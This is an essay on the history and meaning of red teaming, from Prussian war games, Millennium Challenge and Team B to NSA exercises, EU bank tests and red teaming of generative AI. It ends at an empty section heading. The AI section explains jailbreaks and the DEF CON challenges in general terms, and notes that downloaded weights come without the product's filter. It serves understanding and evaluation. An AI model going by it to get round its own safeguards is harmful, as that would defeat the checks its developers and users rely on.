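# Red teaming: how the term changed from war games and penetration testing to generative AI

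## Background: what the term covers and how exercises can be compared

Red teaming is the practice of assigning people to act as an adversary or critic of their own side so that it can find its weaknesses and improve. Armed forces, banks and AI companies all use the term for work that seems to have little else in common.

In a war game, an officer takes command of the enemy. The officer may work alongside the people who wrote the plan, but during the game tries to beat them with the forces and methods a real opponent would have. According to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, Cold War simulations made it familiar to use red for the enemy and blue for the home side.

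In a TIBER exercise, a bank pays outsiders to attack it. The Dutch and German central banks' *TIBER Short Read* describes this red team as a separate group of ethical hackers who try to break into the bank's systems by a combination of means. Under the *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025), the European Central Bank's rulebook for such exercises, they can gather employees' passwords, send deceptive emails, telephone staff with an invented story and enter the organisation under a false identity. The people who defend the network do not know that the attack is an exercise.

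In August 2023, thousands of people signed up for a competition at DEF CON, a hacker conference, to try to make chatbots misbehave. The White House co-hosted the competition, which covered eight AI models. According to CSET, the challenges included getting a model to confidently state a wrong answer to a maths problem and getting it to expose a fake credit card number.

### Language models, refusals and jailbreaks

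Generative AI is software that creates new text, images or audio by following patterns in its training data. A large language model is the kind that works mainly with text, and is the part of a chatbot that generates the replies.

Developers train a language model rather than writing out its behaviour as instructions. They build a network with a vast number of adjustable values, called weights, and feed it text. An algorithm corrects the weights slightly each time the network's prediction of the next piece of text is off. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). It produces a "base model", which can fluently continue almost any text, including text its developer does not want it to produce.

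A second stage, post-training, shapes how the model responds. In one common method, people rate the model's outputs, and the algorithm then makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers use the same methods for safety training (or safety fine-tuning), which is training on additional data to make the model safer. Much of it teaches the model refusals, which are replies that withhold what the user asked for, such as instructions for building a weapon, and usually include a sentence of explanation.

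A prompt is whatever a user submits to a language model, usually a question or instruction in ordinary language. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Writing one does not require programming, so members of the public could take part at DEF CON.

A model's refusals are tendencies learned in training rather than rules written in code, so nobody can inspect the model to see where they will fail. In practice, testers have to find out by trying. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) connects the popularity of adversarial probing to this difficulty of measuring the risks analytically. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), some of the systems attacked with widely accessible jailbreaks resisted them, while others had numerous vulnerabilities.

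Bengio and colleagues distinguish a *model*, the trained program that turns inputs into outputs, from a *system*, which combines one or more models with other components into something ready for use. In their example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access, content processing and links to other applications. The added components may include a filter that blocks harmful inputs or outputs.

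The results of any test depend on whether the testers attack the model alone or the whole product. A prompt that defeats the model's refusals may still fail against the product because the filter catches it. If the developer has released the model's weights, anyone who downloads them gets the model without the filter. The product also has weaknesses that the bare model lacks. For example, an attacker might extract private data through an application connected to the chatbot. A developer who reports a red-team exercise without stating whether the testers attacked the model or the product leaves out a good part of the result.

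### Semantic drift, and what rests on the word

The meaning of "red teaming" has changed as the term moved from the military to computer security and then, quickly, to AI. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), few people in AI without a military or cybersecurity background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The DEF CON competition took place less than a year later. Writers also disagree on whether to hyphenate the term, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out.

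"AI red teaming" is now a loose label for adversarial probing of AI models or of products built on them. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 exercises and methods that go by the name and found that the instructions given to testers, human or automated, vary along thirteen dimensions. Some organisers asked for any harmful behaviour, while others named a single risk, such as medicine or cybersecurity. Testers ranged from lay people recruited through online task platforms to licensed professionals, and time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks. Some organisers never explained what would count as a harmful response. The researchers conclude that two exercises that nominally test the same system for the same class of harm may give their testers almost entirely different instructions.

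Such differences change the findings. In a second step, Feffer and colleagues took five instruction sheets from real exercises, rewrote each for three areas of harm at three levels of detail, and gave the resulting 45 versions to the same AI attacker. The attacker produced 100 attack prompts from each version and aimed them at five language models, making 22,500 attacks in all. Only the instructions varied. The researchers measured the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. The rate was higher when the instructions named the risk very broadly or very precisely than when they fell in between. Worked examples were associated with more successes and explicit definitions of harm with fewer. The attacker was software, and human testers may respond differently to the same wording. Length, examples and definitions also appeared in combination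 in only five source texts, so their separate effects are less certain than the general finding that wording matters.

Professional red teamers also describe their work in different ways. In the interviews for *Organization Matters* (2025), staff at firms that test other companies' AI systems under contract spoke of simulating an adversary to detect technical risks, while several other participants emphasized catching harmful content before it appears. One participant, at a major social media platform, oversees a system that writes comments beneath users' posts. The team there works from a list of assigned keywords and discusses nothing outside it.

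The definition of "red teaming" matters because legislators have begun to write the term into statutes. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* prohibits, among other things, developing an AI system with the intent to encourage people to harm themselves or others. A court can impose a civil penalty of up to $200,000 for each violation that it finds uncurable. A defendant is not liable, however, for a violation that it discovers through "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and the definitions that govern this provision include neither term. The gap may do limited harm here, since the exemption covers testing of any kind, but a company whose staff spent an afternoon typing prompts can invoke the same words as one that hired professionals for three months. After DEF CON, CSET had warned regulators that a testing requirement that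 uses "red-teaming" without a common definition is wide open to interpretation.

The term is even looser in a company's public assurances. When a developer announces that experts have red-teamed its new model, customers, governments and investors take some comfort, but each interprets the term in their own way. A bank's head of security may picture a long covert attack, as the term means at the bank, while the developer may mean something much smaller. According to CSET, definitions and practice vary so much between organisations that a red-teamed model is not necessarily safe or secure. Feffer and Sinha (2024) go further in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, arguing that presenting the practice as a cure for every possible risk verges on security theater, meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer.

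### Six questions for comparing exercises

Feffer and Sinha responded to the confusion with a bank of questions for organisers of AI exercises. A shorter set is enough to lay a war game, a bank break-in and a chatbot test side by side:

1. Which adversary does the red team play?
2. What is in scope?
3. Do the defenders know?
4. What counts as success?
5. Who receives the result?
6. Who must act on it?

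The bank exercise has unusually full answers because European Union law sets them. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), the most important banks and certain other financial firms must undergo "threat-led penetration testing", unless the authorities judge that a firm's size or risk does not justify it. The name is a little misleading, because the Commission modelled its procedure on the ECB's red-teaming framework and uses "red team" for the testers. An ordinary penetration test is an authorised attack on a defined target, often a single system, to find exploitable weaknesses.

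A threat intelligence provider, which must be an outside firm, first spends about four weeks, typically, studying who might plausibly target the bank being tested and how. The provider then proposes scenarios portraying different attackers. The head of the control team, the small group of bank staff who manage the exercise, selects at least three for the testers to carry out. At most one may be based on a hypothetical future threat. The ECB also expects the testers to combine the techniques of several relevant groups rather than simply replay past attacks.

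Settling the scope takes months. The bank lists the critical or important functions that the test will cover, weighing how much the financial sector depends on each and how easily another firm could replace it. The bank's management body and the supervising authority must both approve the list. The attack then runs against live systems that real customers are using, so the limits are strict. The testers may not add systems on their own initiative, destroy equipment without authorisation or deliberately interrupt a critical function. The active phase lasts at least twelve weeks, and the head of the control team and the authority's test managers must both approve any change to the targets during it.

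The bank's defenders, the blue team, do not know about the test. The European Commission reasons that staff who expected a test would be more alert than on a normal working day and so distort the outcome. The control team therefore stays as small as possible and refers to the exercise by a code name. If an employee notices the intrusion and raises the alarm, the control team contains the escalation and proposes a way to continue the test in secret. Under the ECB's framework, the authority's test manager may invalidate a test that is no longer secret.

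The attackers succeed by reaching "flags", which are objectives agreed in advance inside the systems that support the chosen functions, such as the ability to approve a payment. The ECB states explicitly that the bank itself does not pass or fail. A simple score would be hard to interpret anyway, because the control team can give testers who get stuck a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, so that the later stages of the attack still take place. A flag reached with a leg-up is evidence of how the bank's inner defences performed, but weaker evidence of whether an outsider could have got that far alone.

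The results go to a fixed set of people on a fixed timetable. The testers have four weeks after the active phase to deliver a report to the control team, which passes it to the blue team and the authority's test managers. The blue team, by then aware of what happened, writes its own report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the testers and the blue team replay it together step by step. The authority later receives a summary for approval. The results are not routinely published, and testers may not disclose them without authorisation.

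The bank is responsible for acting on the findings. It must submit a remediation plan to its supervisors within eight weeks of the authority's notice that the test reports are complete. For every finding, the plan must give the shortcoming and its root cause, the proposed remedy with its priority and expected completion, and the staff or functions responsible for carrying it out. The bank must also state the risk of not carrying out the remedy.

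## Red teaming in war games, military planning and intelligence

Armed forces and intelligence agencies used red teams for two different jobs well before computer security borrowed the term. In the first, a group of officers plays the enemy, fighting a war game or raiding a base as an opponent would. In the second, the team challenges its own side's plans and beliefs without having to impersonate an opponent, for example by asking whether the fuel will arrive on time.

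The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) distinguishes red teams from red cells. A red team subjects an organisation's plans, programmes, ideas and assumptions to "rigorous analysis and challenge". A red cell adopts the viewpoint, or even the persona, of an adversary or other important party, and may play that role in a war game. The ministry notes that people often confuse the two, and the names of the best-known units add to the confusion. The US Navy's Red Cell, founded in 1984, played terrorists. The CIA's Red Cell, founded in 2001, mainly questioned what the agency's own analysts believed, so it was a red team by the British definition.

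### Playing the enemy

In the 1820s the Prussian army adopted Kriegsspiel, a game in which officers moved blocks representing troops across a map while an umpire decided the outcome of their encounters. The game is a good candidate for the ancestor of red teaming's method, in which a thinking opponent plays under an umpire. Writers on red teaming often trace the colour code to the game's red and blue blocks, but the evidence for a direct link is thin. Having two colours did not necessarily mean that one always stood for the enemy, and between the world wars US planners used blue for their own country, orange for Japan and red for Britain. Red became the usual colour for the enemy when the enemy was the Soviet Union.

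Red teaming is older than its name. The Defense Science Board, a committee of outside experts that advises the US Secretary of Defense, called the term relatively new in its study *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), but its historical examples date back to the 1920s. The successful examples include the war games that the US Naval War College held between 1923 and 1935. The games showed that aircraft carriers could operate independently of battleships, and the Navy considered this when deciding what to buy. The Navy had carriers to fight with after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor crippled its battleships in 1941.

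The board's examples of failure include a Japanese war game held in May 1942. For four days, the staff of the Combined Fleet tested the plan to attack Midway, an American-held atoll in the Pacific. Rear Admiral Ugaki presided and overruled the umpires when their decisions hurt the Japanese side. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *World Naval Developments War Game Raises Questions* (2002), the umpires themselves cancelled the sinking of several Japanese carriers because they did not want to offend their superiors. When someone asked how the main carrier force would respond if American carriers appeared on its flank, the reply was vague, and nobody drew up a response. American carriers did appear there in June, and Japan lost four carriers in the battle. The board adds that many officers left the game thinking the plan underestimated the enemy but did not say so.

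During the 1960s the Pentagon ran political and military games for senior officials. In the Sigma games of 1964, blue players made decisions for the United States and red players for North Vietnam. Bombing did not break the red side's will to fight in the games, yet Washington began a sustained bombing campaign the following year. Officials had some reason to doubt the result, because the red players were Americans guessing what Hanoi would do. Even so, the games had identified the assumption the campaign would depend on, that bombing could make North Vietnam give in.

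Some red teams of this kind look for what an enemy could do, without imitating a particular opponent. In the early 1970s the US Navy set up a programme to look for ways the Soviet Union might find or threaten American submarines carrying nuclear missiles. Its staff used physics and engineering to work out what was technically feasible at sea, and paid little attention to Soviet habits or culture. The Defense Science Board still counted them as surrogate adversaries. The approach protects against an enemy who acts out of character, but it can also identify threats that no real enemy intends to pursue.

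The Navy's Red Cell went further than a war game, which tests a plan, by testing the guards, fences and habits at real bases. Vice Admiral James Lyons set it up in 1984 to find out how well naval bases would withstand terrorists. Richard Marcinko, the founding commander of the commando unit SEAL Team Six, led it. His men slipped into bases, planted dummy explosives and staged hostage-takings. Defenders cannot easily argue with the result of such an intrusion, and computer security specialists later applied the same approach to networks.

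### Challenging one's own side

Intelligence agencies have tended to appoint official dissenters after a disaster. Israeli military intelligence had been confident that Egypt and Syria would not attack. After they did in October 1973, it created a small unit, usually known as the devil's advocate, to write papers arguing against the prevailing assessment and send them to senior decision-makers. George Tenet, the CIA's director, founded the agency's Red Cell within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001 and asked it for speculative papers on what the regular analysts might be missing.

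Reviewers can challenge an intelligence estimate without new secret information. In 1998 a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, then a former defense secretary, reviewed the ballistic missile threat to the United States. The commissioners examined the same data as the intelligence agencies but reached different conclusions because they considered other ways an adversary might obtain a missile. The Defense Science Board credits them with weakening the influence of standard estimates, which mostly extrapolated from what analysts had already seen. A permanent dissenter has a harder time persuading colleagues, who can discount an objection when they know it is the dissenter's job to raise it.

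In 2005 the US Army established the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, to train officers as red teamers. Version 7 of the school's *Red Teaming Handbook* lists three tasks for a red team: supporting planning and decisions, reviewing existing plans critically, and emulating a threat. The school taught the first two and left the third to the Army's intelligence school, so the Army separated planning support and critical review from threat emulation but called all three red teaming.

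The school's teaching starts from the idea that groups fail in predictable ways. Junior members do not contradict senior ones, planners reuse solutions that worked somewhere else, and everyone assumes that people on the other side of the world think as they do. Version 9, the *Red Team Handbook*, contains dozens of exercises meant to interrupt these habits. One is the Key Assumptions Check, which the school took from a textbook for intelligence analysts by Richards Heuer and Randolph Pherson:

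1. The group writes its current conclusion where everyone can see it.
2. It lists every premise, stated or unstated, that has to be true for the conclusion to hold.
3. It questions each premise. Must it be true? Does it hold under all conditions? How confident is the group, and why? Could it have been true once and be false now? How would the conclusion change if it were wrong?
4. It strikes out the premises that the conclusion can do without.
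5. It numbers the rest and draws lines between those that influence or depend on one another. The premise with the most lines is the first to investigate.

A Cold War estimate shows how this might work. Garthoff's *Estimating Soviet Military Intentions and Capabilities* reports that in 1965 American intelligence agencies predicted the Soviet Union would have between 500 and 800 intercontinental missiles by mid-1970. It had 1,371. Garthoff explains that the estimators had explicitly assumed Soviet leaders wanted a satisfactory deterrent, and gave no weight to other reasons for building missiles. In a Key Assumptions Check, the group would list that premise at the second step. At the third, it would have to say what happens to the prediction if the premise is wrong, which in this case is that the upper limit disappears. The exercise could not have revealed what Soviet leaders wanted, but it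 could have shown the estimators that their figure depended on a guess about motives, and where to look for evidence.

The Premortem Analysis, which the school adapted from the psychologist Gary Klein, deals with a plan instead of a judgement. The participants, who must already know the plan, imagine that it has failed, and each spends several minutes alone writing down possible reasons. The leader then goes round the room collecting one reason at a time until everyone's list is finished. Nobody may evaluate the ideas, even by groaning or rolling their eyes. The group then assigns each cause of failure to someone, who proposes a change to the plan, and reviews the list as the plan develops. Because the leader has already told everyone to imagine that the plan failed, junior officers can point out flaws that it would otherwise be insubordinate to mention. The exercise would have required the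 officers who kept quiet at the Midway game to write down reasons the plan might fail.

Neither exercise brings in an adversary, and both depend on what the participants already know. Officers with the same training may accept the same wrong premise at every step. To counter this, the school taught cultural empathy alongside critical thinking and warned commanders against staffing a red team with whomever the unit could most easily spare.

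Meanwhile the definition became broader. Version 7 describes red teaming as a function that gives commanders "an independent capability" to explore alternatives, while version 9 calls it "a flexible cognitive approach to thinking and planning". The UK Ministry of Defence deliberately made a similar change in 2021. It reasoned that formal red teams take time and people to set up and may be too slow for fast-moving events, so individuals should adopt a "red team mindset" and apply quick versions of the techniques to everyday problems. The ministry concedes that this is very similar to critical thinking. The change makes the techniques available to far more people, but people who check their own reasoning are not independent of it, and independence was the original reason for having a separate team. NATO teaches much the same methods as "alternative analysis", a name that does not imply a separate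 team.

### What the Defense Science Board found in 2003

The board's task force adopted what it called an expanded view of red teaming. In this view, an organisation sets up a red team to challenge its own plans, programmes and assumptions, and this deliberate challenge distinguishes red teaming from other management tools. The task force admitted that the boundary is not sharp. It counted surrogate adversaries, devil's advocates and general advisory boards that offer a leader independent judgement as red teams. Including advisory boards stretches the term a long way, since most large organisations have advisers and few would think of them as a red team.

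The task force also sorted challenges by level. At the strategic level, a red team questions an organisation's assumptions and vision. At the operational level, it may question a commander's war plan or the mix of weapons a department is buying. At the tactical level, it challenges a unit in training or a programme in development. The level affects how easily anyone can tell whether the red team was right. A unit in training learns the same day that its opponents got behind it, but a challenge to an organisation's direction may take years to prove correct and often threatens the people who commissioned it.

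William Schneider, the board's chairman, called the Defense Department's record with red teams "mixed at best". One programme in the study, on submarine security, had lasted some thirty years. It had steady funding, access to the details of the submarines it was studying, and freedom to criticise. Its staff answered directly to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order corrections.

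The other programme looked for simple ways to defeat American missile defences. For each mission, the organisers gathered about half a dozen young officers and civilians with recent engineering degrees, gave them no classified information about the defences, and asked them to devise countermeasures. The teams often built these with commercial electronics and standard machine tools. They completed more than a dozen missions, and several of their devices worked in flight tests. The task force could not establish that this work had much effect on the missile defence programme, and apparently nobody had to act on the results.

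The task force attributed red team failures to both the teams and the organizations that use them. Team members may not take the assignment seriously, and task force members who had served on red teams recalled rarely receiving a clear objective. A team may lose its independence to the bureaucracy or by trying to work out what the sponsor wants to hear. It may be too far removed from the decision to influence it, have too little contact with the people it is challenging, or leak its findings and lose the leaders' trust. Teams that play the enemy may also make the enemy too much like their own side, or not be good enough to give it an interesting fight.

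The conditions for success largely answer these failures:

- The organisation's culture values internal criticism. The task force thought this might be the most important condition, and observed that the organisations most in need of red teams often lack it.
- Senior leaders provide "top cover", meaning that they protect the team and make sure that decision-makers consider its findings seriously, though they need not accept them.
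- The team is independent of the programme it is challenging, but accountable for being relevant, timely and discreet.
- Red and blue interact closely, so that blue comes away with sharper skills or a better plan.
- The organisation selects members with unusual care, since many talented people are unsuited to the work.
- The timing is right. Managers often call in a red team after spending most of the money, but one that arrives too early and criticises too heavily can kill a promising idea.

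The task force drew this list from briefings and its members' own experience. It did not systematically compare organisations that met the conditions with ones that did not, so the list is informed opinion. Others have reached similar conclusions, including the political scientist Micah Zenko, who studied military, intelligence and commercial red teams for his 2015 book *Red Team*. His first recommendation is that the boss support the red team, and he also recommends being willing to hear bad news and act on it.

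### Millennium Challenge 2002

In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command, which developed ways for the services to fight together, staged an exercise called Millennium Challenge. It broke several of the rules that the board's study set out a year later. Zenko's *Millennium Challenge* (2015) describes it as the most ambitious and costly military simulation in American history at that point. About 13,500 people took part, mostly at command posts. Blue, the American side, had the forces that planners expected the United States to possess five years later, and it faced an unnamed adversary. The outcome was to inform decisions on strategy and weapons purchases. General William Kernan, the head of the command, told reporters, "The OPFOR has the ability to win here," using the military abbreviation for an opposing force. Fabius Maximus' *Recommended reading* (2008), a blog post, quotes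 the remark from Army Times coverage.

Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine lieutenant general, commanded the red force. According to OODA Loop's *Preparing to Fail*, he decided early in the game to strike first at 16 American warships and amphibious vessels that were notionally steaming into the Persian Gulf. His simulated attack, which used fast patrol boats and converted civilian craft, sank much of the fleet. The exercise's controllers then restored the ships and restarted the game.

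After the restart, they ordered red to switch on its anti-aircraft radars so that blue could destroy them, and barred it from firing on aircraft bringing in blue's troops. Van Riper also complained that officials had kept him from using some weapons and tactics and had made him reveal where his units were. "It simply became a scripted exercise," he told Army Times. In a classified report to the exercise's sponsors, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), the opposing force's senior mentor described the restrictions and warned that they could influence the evaluation of the concepts being tested.

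Naval Gazing (2018), a blog on naval affairs, defends the restart. It points out that Millennium Challenge was mainly a test of new operational concepts and also a training event, and was never meant to find out who would win. If one side's surprise would have ended a real operation early, the sensible course was to learn from it, reset and carry on with the rest of the programme. This is a reasonable argument for refloating the ships, because thousands of people had gathered for the exercise and sending them home after the first attack would have wasted most of it.

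It is a much weaker argument for the orders that followed. A landing that succeeds because the defenders are not allowed to shoot at the aircraft does not show whether it would succeed against defenders who are. The command seems to have recognised part of the problem. According to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*, its after-action review acknowledged that the organisers had constrained free play to secure a blue victory, and blue still failed to achieve all its goals. In October 2002, the U.S. Naval Institute treated it as still disputed whether the exercise had been scripted. A year later, the Defense Science Board concluded that the exercise was "more demonstration than experiment".

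The board also held that an experiment fails only if nobody learns anything from it, even if the concept being tested fails. By that standard, the opening attack was the most valuable part of Millennium Challenge, because it exposed a weakness that blue's commanders had not prepared for. It is much less clear what the command did with the finding. Van Riper later called on the command to explain publicly how the exercise had influenced the Defense Department's view of "effects-based operations", an approach to planning that starts from the effects a commander wants to have on the enemy.

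### Team B

Sponsors shaped the results of both Millennium Challenge and the CIA's Team B experiment of 1976, in the first by limiting what the red team could do and in the second by choosing who was on the team.

The experiment grew out of a dispute over National Intelligence Estimates, the American intelligence agencies' joint judgements for the president. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of prominent outsiders, believed the estimates were understating Soviet progress in strategic weapons, mainly long-range nuclear forces. In August 1975 its chairman proposed a "competitive analysis" to President Ford. William Colby, then the CIA's director, suggested that the panel first examine an estimate already in preparation. The panel did so, found weaknesses, and repeated the proposal in April 1976. George H. W. Bush, who had replaced Colby, agreed.

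The agencies' analysts became Team A, and three groups of outsiders with access to the same data formed the B side. One group studied Soviet air defences and another the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet objectives and is the group people usually mean by Team B. Its report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), states that its task was to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious than the estimates allowed. It also acknowledges that the organisers deliberately picked members known for taking "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The members had at most twelve weeks to read a vast amount of material and write the report, and they acknowledged that it suffered from the haste.

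Their main charge was mirror-imaging, the habit of assuming that an opponent will think as one's own side would in the same position. Americans generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, and Team B wrote that the analysts had therefore assumed Soviet leaders did too. The group concluded that those leaders believed they could fight and win such a war. Mirror-imaging is a real failing, and the Defense Science Board later listed it among the ways red teams themselves go wrong. The agencies had also made poor forecasts. Besides the low ones of the 1960s, Garthoff records a December 1957 estimate that the Soviet Union could have up to 500 intercontinental missiles by mid-1961, when it had four.

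Team B's specific claims have held up poorly. The group forecast that the Soviet Union would build perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but it had 235 that year. Its reasoning about submarines was worse, because it treated a lack of evidence as a sign of a threat. Soviet scientists had been spending heavily on ways of detecting submarines without listening for them, and American intelligence had found no working system. Team B called this absence "difficult to understand", given the money, and suggested that the Soviets might already have put such a system into service. More sensibly, it also recommended that scientists of unquestioned neutrality review the matter. With the records largely declassified, Garthoff judged that virtually all of Team B's criticisms of the official estimates had proved wrong, and that on several important points its corrections had exaggerated the danger.

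Defenders put more weight on the group's view of Soviet doctrine. Ten years later, Pipes's *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* presented the episode as part of Washington's move away from the doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the report with changing how the CIA evaluated the Soviet threat, and considers mirror-imaging a continuing fault in American assessments. The defenders have a point, because Soviet war plans were offensive. But as the political scientist Richard Betts has pointed out, how a government would fight a nuclear war is a separate question from whether it wants one, and there were many signs that Soviet leaders were anxious to avoid it. Team B also emphasized the fear that the Soviet Union was seeking the ability to destroy American forces in a first strike. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces'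 *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) argues that the outcome of such an attack would have been so uncertain that the capability probably could not have brought any political gain.

*The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978), a report by the Senate's intelligence committee, examined only the procedure and did not try to decide which side had been right about the Soviet Union. The committee found outside review of the estimates legitimate and even desirable, but concluded that the make-up of the panel on Soviet objectives had "predetermined" the outcome. That panel also spent much of its time attacking old estimates, although the ground rules called for alternatives to the current one. The agencies made matters worse by sending relatively junior specialists to debate famous and articulate opponents. Garbled, one-sided details then leaked to the press. Senator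 Gary Hart went further in a separate statement, calling the exercise little more than camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He noted that the agencies taking part in an estimate could already record their dissent, and often did.

The two technical panels did better. The committee found that they had a real exchange of views with the agencies' analysts and clearly contributed to the estimates. All the panels had the same sponsors and worked in the same months, which makes the comparison useful, but they differed in more than membership. Missile accuracy is a narrower question than a government's aims, and evidence can settle more of it.

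The committee wanted outside critiques to continue, with broadly representative panels and closer supervision. The Team A/Team B Analysis procedure in the Army school's *Red Team Handbook* partly meets these aims. The organiser identifies the competing views and assigns a team to each. Every team presents its argument, reasoning, key assumptions and key evidence in the same format. An independent jury of peers questions the teams, hears their rebuttals, and either picks the strongest case or asks for more research. The 1976 experiment had no such jury, and no panel was assigned to argue that the estimates overstated how threatening Soviet aims were.

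## Vulnerability assessment, penetration testing and red teaming in computer security

Computer security specialists already had ways of finding weaknesses when they borrowed the military idea of a team that plays the enemy. In careful usage, vulnerability assessment, penetration testing and red teaming differ in how far the testers go and what they are trying to learn.

A vulnerability assessment is a systematic search for known weaknesses. Assessors usually rely mainly on software that checks each machine on a network against a list of published flaws and unsafe settings. The assessment ends with a ranked list of the weaknesses found. Assessors generally do not try to exploit them, so the list may include flaws that no attacker could reach.

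In a penetration test, testers have the owner's permission to attack a defined target for a limited time. They look for weaknesses they can exploit, and they may combine several minor flaws into a serious one. The result shows whether people with their skills could break into that system, and how.

In red teaming, a group copies the methods of a plausible attacker and goes after something that attacker would want. It may use any route the rules allow, including the organisation's staff and buildings, and it tests the defenders as well as the machines. The red team stops when it reaches its objective or the exercise ends. It does not try to list every weakness, since one way in may be all it needs. When the team copies a particular kind of real attacker, specialists call this adversary emulation.

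### From tiger teams to the NSA's red team

In the 1960s, organisations began to let many people use one large computer at once over communication lines, a practice called time-sharing. Participants at a June 1965 conference heard that an employee of the host, the government contractor System Development Corporation, had easily undermined the safeguards on the company's time-sharing computer. They asked for studies of how to break such protection. By the 1970s, the US government and its contractors were using "tiger teams", groups who tried to break into computers so that the owners could fix the weaknesses they found.

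James P. Anderson, whose company studied the security of an Air Force system at the Pentagon, described an attack as a sequence of steps. The attacker finds an exploitable flaw, designs an attack around it and tests it. The attacker then takes over a communication line that someone is using, enters the attack and extracts information. Nobody in this sequence is trying to catch the attacker, so by modern definitions the tiger teams were doing penetration testing.

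The testers broke into the computers almost every time. This was strong evidence that they were insecure, but a test that every system fails cannot show which systems are safer or whether a new safeguard has helped.

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and helps protect the government's own, extended testing to the people defending the networks. In June 1997 its staff played hackers working for a hostile state in an exercise called Eligible Receiver, and broke into Defense Department networks with publicly available tools. Most of the defenders had no warning.

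The agency's view of the work appears in *The Cyber Operations Readiness Triad (CORT)* (2001), a white paper in the annexes to a Defense Science Board report. It divides the search for vulnerabilities into three levels:

1. A *vulnerability assessment* is a review of an organisation's security policies, plans and procedures. The assessors need no special legal authority, and the NSA had begun to train contractors to do it.
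2. A *vulnerability evaluation* is an in-depth technical examination of the organisation's systems. The evaluators look for "any and all vulnerabilities", whoever might exploit them. Because they touch the network, the NSA's lawyers have to approve the work.
3. *Red teaming* is an attack by an opposing force, either without notice or as part of a larger military exercise. The Secretary of Defense has to approve it.

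The terms have since changed meaning. The first level is a review of documents, and today's vulnerability assessment, with its automated scan, is closer to the second. Penetration testing has no level of its own. The paper distinguishes most clearly between the second and third levels. Second-level evaluators try to find every flaw. The paper quotes a draft Defense Department definition of a red team as an "independent, threat-based, and simulated opposition force" that works for a limited time. The NSA also used its exercises to measure how well an organisation detected an attack, responded and recovered.

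The white paper was partly a bid by the NSA to lead all such work in the Defense Department, and it argued that contractors should take part in red teaming only under the agency's authority. Some of the reasons were practical. The NSA's red team had classified tools, legal powers, trusted contacts inside the organisations it attacked and a procedure for telling its own intrusions from real ones. The agency planned to go from eight exercises in the 2000 fiscal year to 24 a year from 2004. It did not gain sole control of red teaming, but the department's later rules made it responsible for certifying the armed services' cyber red teams.

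### Current US definitions

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes security standards for the US government's civilian agencies, takes its definition of *red team* from the glossary for national security systems. The definition describes an authorised group that imitates how a possible adversary could attack an organisation or exploit its weaknesses. The group aims to improve security by showing what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders, so an exercise that produced only a list of successful break-ins would meet half of that aim. The definition has limited authority, because NIST states in its *Glossary* that readers should not treat the entries as official or preferred.

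Agencies get their instructions from NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), also known as SP 800-53, a catalogue of safeguards. Control CA-8 covers penetration testing. According to the text reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, such testing "goes beyond automated vulnerability scanning" and requires people with proven technical skills. These testers have limited time, resources and skill, so a system that withstands their tests may still be vulnerable to a greater effort.

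Red team exercises are an optional addition to the same control, listed as CA-8(2). *CA-8 Penetration Testing*, another copy of the text, explains that penetration testing may be mainly laboratory-based, while red team exercises can reflect real-world conditions and include deceptive emails, telephone calls and looking over someone's shoulder. The version published by Open Security Architecture labels independent penetration testing, but not red team exercises, as standard for high-impact systems.

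NIST's CA-8(2) lets each organisation specify the exercises it will run. The exercises must simulate an adversary and follow rules of engagement, but the control sets no minimum length and does not require secrecy or research into real attackers. An agency could satisfy it with a week's work or a six-month campaign.

### Copying an attacker's methods

Adversary emulation starts with threat intelligence about likely attackers. Analysts usually describe an attacker's methods at three levels, known as tactics, techniques and procedures. A tactic is an intermediate goal, such as obtaining passwords. A technique is a general way of reaching that goal, such as copying passwords from a computer's memory. A procedure is the exact way a particular group carries out a technique, including the program it runs.

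MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, publishes a free catalogue of attackers' techniques called ATT&CK. It arranges techniques under the tactics they serve and lists those that investigators have attributed to each known group. A red team can choose a group and work through its techniques, while the defenders use the same list to check which ones they would notice. The catalogue leaves out groups that nobody has caught and techniques that nobody has described, so a team that followed it strictly would rehearse old attacks.

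The rules of engagement are the written agreement on what the red team may attack, how and when it may do so, and how it reports. The agreement protects the team by authorising its work, much of which would otherwise be a crime. It also protects the organisation, which is letting strangers into systems it depends on, by setting out whom the team calls if something breaks and what happens to any private data it sees.

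Testing without notice makes a realistic exercise possible, but defenders who believe an attack is real may call the police or warn other companies. The people running the exercise therefore need a way to prevent this without revealing why.

### One bank through a threat-led test

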